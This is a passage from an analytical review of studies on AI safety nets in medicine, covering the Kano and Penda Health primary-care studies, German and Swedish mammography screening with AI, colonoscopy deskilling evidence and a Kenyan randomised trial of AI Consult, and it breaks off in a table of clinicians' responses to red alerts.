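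Missing information explains some of the poor advice. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's record of the symptoms and examination along with the worker's plan, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the worker's plan less like the physician's.

### Why reviewers of the notes saw more improvement

Three academic physicians in Kano reviewed the notes of 59 patients, two for each patient. They saw both of the worker's plans in random order, the physician's notes and the test results, but they never met the patients. The researchers had picked these cases because the on-site physician had found serious potential harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The table compares the ratings for the same 59 patients, with changes in percentage points:

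| | Academic reviewers: original plans | Change after AI advice | On-site physicians: original plans | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic ratings, but none were in the on-site ratings. With only 59 patients, part of this gap could be due to chance, and the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. But the on-site and academic physicians also judged individual plans differently, and their agreement on short-term harm was barely better than chance, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.06.

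Much of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. One patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The AI advised measuring the blood pressure again, treating it if it stayed high, and taking care with the painkiller naproxen, which can raise it. A reviewer reading the notes would probably see this advice as a clear improvement. The physician in the clinic might have thought that the advice did nothing for the pain, or that the patient was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets. The clinic's instructions to the AI described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

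The academic reviewers may have been right. They had four years of postgraduate training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians were also judging each plan against their own diagnosis, so they might not have given the AI credit for noticing something they had overlooked. The laboratory results show that they did overlook things, since they planned tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, but those results do not show much benefit from the AI either. Following the patients could not settle the disagreement, because none of them received the treatment in the workers' plans.

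Reviews of notes cannot account for symptoms that the health worker never asked about. Neither the AI nor the reviewer has that information, so a revised plan can fit the notes better without fitting the patient. Reviewers who check for standard steps are also likely to rate a plan higher when the AI's advice adds them. These limits apply to Korom and colleagues' error ratings at Penda and to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 Kenyan records. By contrast, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in Kenya, counted treatment failures among the patients themselves and found no significant difference between groups.

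## Observing safety nets in routine care

In Kano, a physician re-examined every patient, which few health systems could afford outside a study. In routine care, nobody repeats the clinicians' work, so researchers have to judge a safety net's effect from the clinicians' records. The largest set of such records comes from the German breast screening programme.

### How German radiologists chose when to use AI

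In PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI was a later version of Vara's decision referral system, which tags some scans as normal and warns radiologists when they clear a highly suspicious one.

A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group, though only one radiologist used the viewer for 152,970 of them. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

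Radiologists could choose the viewer for each scan, and their worklist already showed which scans had the normal tag. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and the rest in their usual software. They did this because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four of a woman's images at once, and because colleagues at the consensus conference could not easily see marks made in different software. But the habit moved easy scans into the AI group and cancers into the control group. If every radiologist had always done this, nearly all the cancers would have ended up in the control group, however good the AI was.

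The researchers learned of the problem during data collection and had to replace their planned analysis. They tried several statistical methods on simulated data and kept the only one that removed the bias and still had enough power to detect a difference. This method estimates how likely each scan was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. It gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, and little weight to those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.

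| | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the gap in recalls nearly disappears and the gain in cancer detection grows to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), so the case for the AI depends heavily on the adjustment.

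Two checks give good reason to trust the increase. The results hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for age, breast density and screening round. When they replaced the AI in the analysis with a pretend intervention that should have no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain, though probably not enough to explain the whole increase. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which also monitored the AI's output during the study.

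It is less certain how much finding the extra cancers helps the women. About 60% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Early detection may save a woman's life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have harmed her. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether the AI group has fewer interval cancers.

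### From 3,959 alerts to 204 cancers

The overall detection rate combines the effects of the normal tags and the warnings. The researchers also counted what happened at each step after the AI rated a scan in the AI group as highly suspicious:

| Step | Women | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Radiologist had cleared the scan and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
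| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

For the 1,726 women whose alert never appeared, the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious. Radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each cancer that followed, which is a light burden for a screening programme. Of the women recalled because of an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women.

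The 204 cancers are about one in eight of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, because each scan also had a second reader who could have sent it to the consensus conference. But the count amounts to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the gain of 1.0 estimated in the adjusted comparison, although the two figures come from quite different calculations.

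After an alert, the programme also recalled 337 women who were not diagnosed with cancer. The radiologists rejected another 1,156 alerts. Some of those rejections spared healthy women a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected. Nobody yet knows the proportions, because the women whose alerts were rejected did not have further tests.

Normal tags could add a different kind of error if a radiologist trusts a tag on a scan that shows cancer. In the AI group, 8,032 scans went to the consensus conference despite a normal tag. The programme recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans and found 20 cancers, which the AI would have cleared but human readers caught.

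Among scans that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in about 1 in 7,700, against 1 in 4,300 (25 cancers) in the control group. The tag might have made them less watchful. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans on which the AI gave no verdict. However, the AI group did not recall a smaller share of the women with tagged scans (1.2%, against 1.1% in the control group), and with so few cancers the gap in detection could be due to chance. Some control readers had also seen the tag in the worklist before they switched software.

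The researchers calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged scans. Compared with the control group, reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would have been 16.7% higher, but the programme would have missed the 20 cancers. Like a replay of stored scans, this calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

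### AI Consult as a button

Primary care often has no definitive test like a biopsy, so researchers studying its safety nets usually rely on a physician's opinion of the notes. This matters at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to send the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers July to September 2024, when clinicians used the button in 47% of 78,366 consultations. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. They compared the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes:

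| Reviewers' judgement | Visits |
|---|---|
| First notes raised a safety concern | 547 |
| Clinician reduced that risk after the advice | 118 (67 fully, 51 partly) |
| Advice was potentially harmful | 115 |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) |
| Clinician changed nothing because of the advice | 917 |

The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully mitigated in all 118 visits, but its detailed results show full mitigation in only 67. Per 1,000 visits, clinicians reduced a risk in about 80 and adopted at least some harmful advice in about 46. If we count only full corrections and full adoptions, the figures are 46 and 17. Both comparisons favour the AI, though not by a wide margin, and neither shows whether the harms avoided were worse than those added.

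In one visit, a clinician diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with a cold, then added anaemia to the diagnosis after the AI pointed out signs of it in her blood results. In another, the AI failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a dangerous ectopic pregnancy. Some mistakes came from local shorthand, such as when the AI read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

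The researchers stress that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 58% is the share of harmful advice that appeared in the final notes, while the 22% is the share of risky first notes that became safer. Because the two percentages measure different things, they don't show that clinicians adopted bad advice more readily than good.

A later audit also found that most of the advice rated as a major safety concern involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. In those cases the clinician and the AI made the same error, so the clinician had no new advice to adopt. In Kano, where researchers could compare similar suggestions, health workers adopted helpful and unhelpful ones at nearly the same rate, which is a more believable finding but still a worrying one.

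In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records for the visits with harmful advice and found no resulting injuries.

The review had no comparison group, so other questions remain open. Clinicians chose when to press the button, perhaps for their harder cases. They may also have asked for advice before they finished writing, so they could have already planned some of the changes that seem to come from the AI's advice. One physician alone judged most of the visits, and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases of harmful advice rated as a major concern.

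### Green, yellow and red alerts

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for it. The new version runs whenever a clinician moves on from an important field in the record. These fields cover the main complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

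- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom and colleagues describe how much the check's usefulness depended on small details. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In an early test, acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, which could lead to a chain of pop-ups. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. During the first weeks of real use, replies slowed because so many clinicians were using the system at once, and Penda had to rebuild part of the software to bring the average response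 time below three seconds.

To see whether clinicians acted on alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. Korom and colleagues also compared the final colours with the opinions of independent physicians, who rated a sample of the notes without seeing the alerts. The table shows how often these physicians found an error:

| Error in | Final colour red | Yellow | Green |
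|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. A green tick is weak reassurance, since physicians found an error in a fifth of the green diagnoses and a third of the green treatments. The AI and the physicians may agree partly because they read the same notes. If a clinician asked a question but did not record the answer, both would count it as missing.

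Clinicians complained that some alerts kept returning for no good reason. One reported red alerts for giving injections to patients who, according to the notes, could not keep medicine down. Clinicians seem to ignore advice less often than they partly follow it. In the later Kenyan randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reviewers judged that clinicians had fully followed 19.5% of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest.

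### Coaching and error rates at Penda

Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It chose them at random within each clinic, which makes the comparison stronger than PRAIM's. However, the study had only 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without, and some had left before it started. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

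Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. The reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% in treatment errors (7% to 18%) come from the main study period, from March onwards. They amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for the clinic, the patient's age and sex, and differences between clinicians.

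The benefit appeared mostly after Penda began to actively promote the tool. In February, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. From March, colleagues at each clinic coached the clinicians who had the tool, teaching sessions covered cases where an alert had helped, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. The rate in this group fell to about 20% of visits, while the rate among clinicians without the AI stayed near 40%.

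| Reduction in errors | February | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Neither of the February reductions was statistically significant. Korom and colleagues conclude that active rollout was crucial. It was probably important, but Penda also fixed the slow replies and adjusted the alerts during February, and clinicians gained practice throughout. No group received the finished software without the coaching, so the study can't separate the effects of the software from those of the coaching.

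The coaching might also have reduced errors by itself. Clinicians with AI Consult received feedback and encouragement to improve, and those without it did not receive the same programme. Visits with AI Consult were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors in the AI group even among visits of similar length, but a language model rated the errors for that analysis, and the clinicians who took longer may have had harder cases.

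Rating visits from the notes could also bias the results. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and they had a reason to write notes the AI would approve of, because managers ranked them by its approval. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits and found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 12.7% that physicians found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to satisfy a language model. The physicians' ratings are less susceptible to this effect, but it could still have influenced them.

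The comparison could instead understate the benefit, since a clinician reported that better notes among AI users had spread to colleagues without the tool.

All 36 clinicians in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. In Kano, nearly all the health workers said the same, but the physicians who examined their patients saw little improvement. Such surveys are useful for learning whether clinicians will accept a tool, but they are poor evidence of whether it works.

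OpenAI states in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that it paid for the research and advised on further development of the tool. It also took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the study's 18 authors work for OpenAI and ten work for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. The raters didn't know which group each visit came from, which protects against some kinds of bias but can't correct for the coaching or the longer notes.

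### Two deaths at Penda

Staff at Penda can file a safety report when a patient suffers harm or comes close to it. During the study they filed 12, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. The difference is too small to draw a conclusion from. Two of these patients died, one in each group.

The patient in the group without the AI was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult was running in the background and raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The alerts recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts, so it is unclear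 whether the clinician saw them.

Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the AI correctly. This may be right, since the advice was specific and apparently sound, but the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Red alerts were also common. At least a third of visits in the AI group and nearly half in the other group started with one, so a red alert before a death is not remarkable by itself. A fairer test would measure how often similar alerts appeared for patients with the same symptoms who recovered.

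In three other reports from the AI group, AI Consult failed to prevent the error. One involved a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, and another involved a missed positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. That is reassuring about frequent, obvious harm, but staff file reports only when they notice a problem, so they would probably never report an error that caused harm months later or in a patient who went elsewhere.

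### Colonoscopy before and after AI arrived

Using a safety net can also change how clinicians work without it. If they lose skills by relying on it, they make more errors themselves and may become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying this because it has a standard measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

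In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

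Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so doctors could not pick the easy patients for it as the German radiologists had done.

But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them besides the use of AI. The centres performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each centre. A busier doctor may search less carefully. The patients also differed, and the records did not give the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, so a seasonal change or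 some other trend could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that the AI alone caused the decline.

The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were too few advanced adenomas to rule out an important change.

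AI could plausibly have this effect. In earlier research, doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI, perhaps because they were waiting for the computer to mark a polyp. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change skill reallocation. In their view, doctors who can rely on a tool for one task practise that task less and focus more on others. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

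In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. They also pointed out that if the doctors in a randomised trial use AI for some patients and not others, a loss of skill could lower their results without AI and make the AI look better than it is.

### Later evidence on deskilling

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies have since found none.

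Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not need laboratory results:

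| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level. Of the 13 doctors, six had a lower rate than before, five had a higher one and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what we would expect by chance.

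This does not refute the Polish result. For experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss of skill in this group.

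Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and a habit of waiting for the computer might fade once doctors stop using AI. If this is correct, the risk is greatest for clinicians who use AI most of the time and occasionally have to work without it, for example during a system failure.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign. In that study, detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors might have improved over such a long period anyway.

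AI Consult could be a better teacher than a program that marks polyps, because it gives a reason for each alert. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert. To tell the difference, Penda would have to switch AI Consult off for some of the clinicians who had used it and have someone examine their patients independently.

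## Randomised trials in routine care

In the German study, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and at Penda, only the clinicians who had AI Consult received coaching, so the groups in both studies differed in more than the AI. Two large randomised trials have since compared safety nets with ordinary care, with apparently conflicting results. AI improved breast screening in Sweden but did not clearly help primary care patients in Kenya.

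### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design and early results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

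Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists viewed after first reading the mammogram without the marks. The AI separately flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI added AI as a safety layer but also removed the second radiologist for about 92% of women. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so the AI had to find roughly that many more to make up for the loss.

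The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score early, although doing so risks automation bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to look harder when they knew it was likely. The German system, by contrast, shows its warning only after a radiologist has cleared the scan.

The scores sorted the women well. These are the results for the first 39,690 women to receive one:

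| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The AI flagged 490 of the women with a score of 10 as being in the riskiest 1%. Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. The radiologists were clearly still using their own judgement, though only later follow-up could show whether any of the 301 women they cleared had cancer.

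The hospital's image archive assigned each woman to a group automatically after her mammogram. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did, so they could have read one group's images more carefully. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

### More cancers from fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report what screening found in the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, add the cancers that doctors diagnosed later. The false alarms and interval cancers in the table are calculated from their figures:

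| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls, with 76 more cancers detected and 7 more false alarms. Cancer detection was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that, for the first 80,000 women, the reduction in readings saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour.

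MASAI's result is better than one would expect from most of the earlier studies. When Warren and colleagues had radiologists arbitrate between human and AI readings, most of the apparent gain disappeared. In MASAI the gain remained after radiologists had made the final decisions. The trial can't show which feature was responsible, because screening in the AI group combined the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%.

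### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The better test of whether women benefit is whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds (interval cancers), since finding more cancers at screening does not prove benefit. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. They also include many of the shared errors that researchers can't count by replaying stored scans, although not every interval cancer is an error. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

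A programme short of radiologists might accept an AI that is no better than double reading, provided it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority trial tests this. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers than with double reading.

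There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority. A ratio slightly above 1 could also have met it, so non-inferiority does not mean that AI is better or even exactly as good. At the upper limit, AI-supported reading would lead to about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% fewer readings is a value judgement.

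The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. A breast radiologist in Barcelona treats the 12% as a real improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes it as non-significant. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of that size.

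The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it partly reflects the increase in detection. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises when screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the woman. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from extra detection alone.

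The extra cancers found in MASAI are more reassuring than those in the German study, most of which were ductal carcinoma in situ. Only 23 of MASAI's 76 extra cancers were in situ, and about half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to progress. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though these interval cancer counts are only descriptive.

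The number of cancers found at the next screening round should fall if the AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, but not if it is finding harmless ones. MASAI has not measured deaths or overdiagnosis, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The trial also tested only one AI system on one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the mammograms at one centre. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

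### The trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Ambrose Agweyu and colleagues, reports a Kenyan trial of whether a safety net leaves patients better off. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival.

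The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event.

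Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so the adjusted result suggests about 23% fewer failures with AI, although the raw rate was slightly higher. Neither difference is statistically significant.

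### How adjustment reversed the result

The adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic and allows for some clinicians having more failures than others. The adjustment made a difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

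Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result. One treats sicker patients, and most of them happen to see clinicians with AI:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

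AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, yet the combined rate is higher with AI. A similar reversal probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Imbalances like this are usually small when a trial randomises thousands of patients individually. Agweyu and colleagues could not randomise by patient, because clinicians would remember the AI's advice from one patient to the next. They randomised only 103 clinicians, so the groups were more likely to differ by chance in where they worked. Korom and colleagues avoided part of this problem in the earlier Penda study by randomising within each clinic.

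The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between the groups being compared. However, a benefit that appears only after adjustment still warrants some caution, even in a randomised trial.

### Clustering and statistical power

Randomising clinicians also makes each patient less informative. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because a careless clinician may fail many of them and a careful one very few. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those patients' results are:

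design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) of only about 0.006. Even with a correlation this small, 9,000 patients provide only as much information as 6,000 individually randomised patients would.

The trial was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate was an ambitious target for a tool that clinicians could ignore. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to about 1.55%. With the same design effect, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall of that size, and would have needed about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance.

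The control group had a 2% failure rate, as the trial's plan had assumed, although the article partly attributes the imprecise result to a lower event rate than expected. The effect, if there was one, was probably smaller than the researchers had hoped.

Contamination could have hidden some of the benefit by making the two groups more alike. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned from the AI. A software error also briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded protocol violations. Some control clinicians may also have used the tool earlier, since Penda's previous study ended only days before this trial began.

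### Better notes but similar care

The panel also rated 2,000 visits from the notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. All three differences were statistically significant.

Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that AI improved care as well as documentation, but the evidence on care is weaker because the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record. A physician who reads a sensible plan in the notes can't tell how much of it the clinician understood or carried out.

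The trial also measured several specific decisions, and these hardly differed between the groups:

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38 °C or more who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions with a negative malaria test or none | 20% | 24% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Adults classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 50% | 54% |
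| Young children assessed for malnutrition who received the diagnosis | 38% | 36% |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it favoured the control group. The researchers suggest that the AI had already identified some of those patients as having diabetes, but did not test this explanation. The malaria figures come from only 59 prescriptions, so they are weak evidence either way.

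One measure of treatment did improve. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, which is more than the 4 cents it cost to run the language model for a visit. The researchers did this analysis after the trial and tested several categories of medicine, so the saving could be due to chance.

Visit length may partly explain why the trial's results differed from those of Penda's earlier study. In that study, clinicians with AI Consult took longer over each visit, while in the trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in the trial also had no special incentive to use the tool, whereas Korom and colleagues saw error rates fall mostly after coaching began. The trial may therefore be a better test of installing the software alone than of installing it with coaching.

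### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Reviewers then decided whether the clinician had been justified in following the advice or not. The breakdown comes from the counts in a diagram by Agweyu and colleagues:

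| Clinician's response | Alerts | Reviewers thought it justified |
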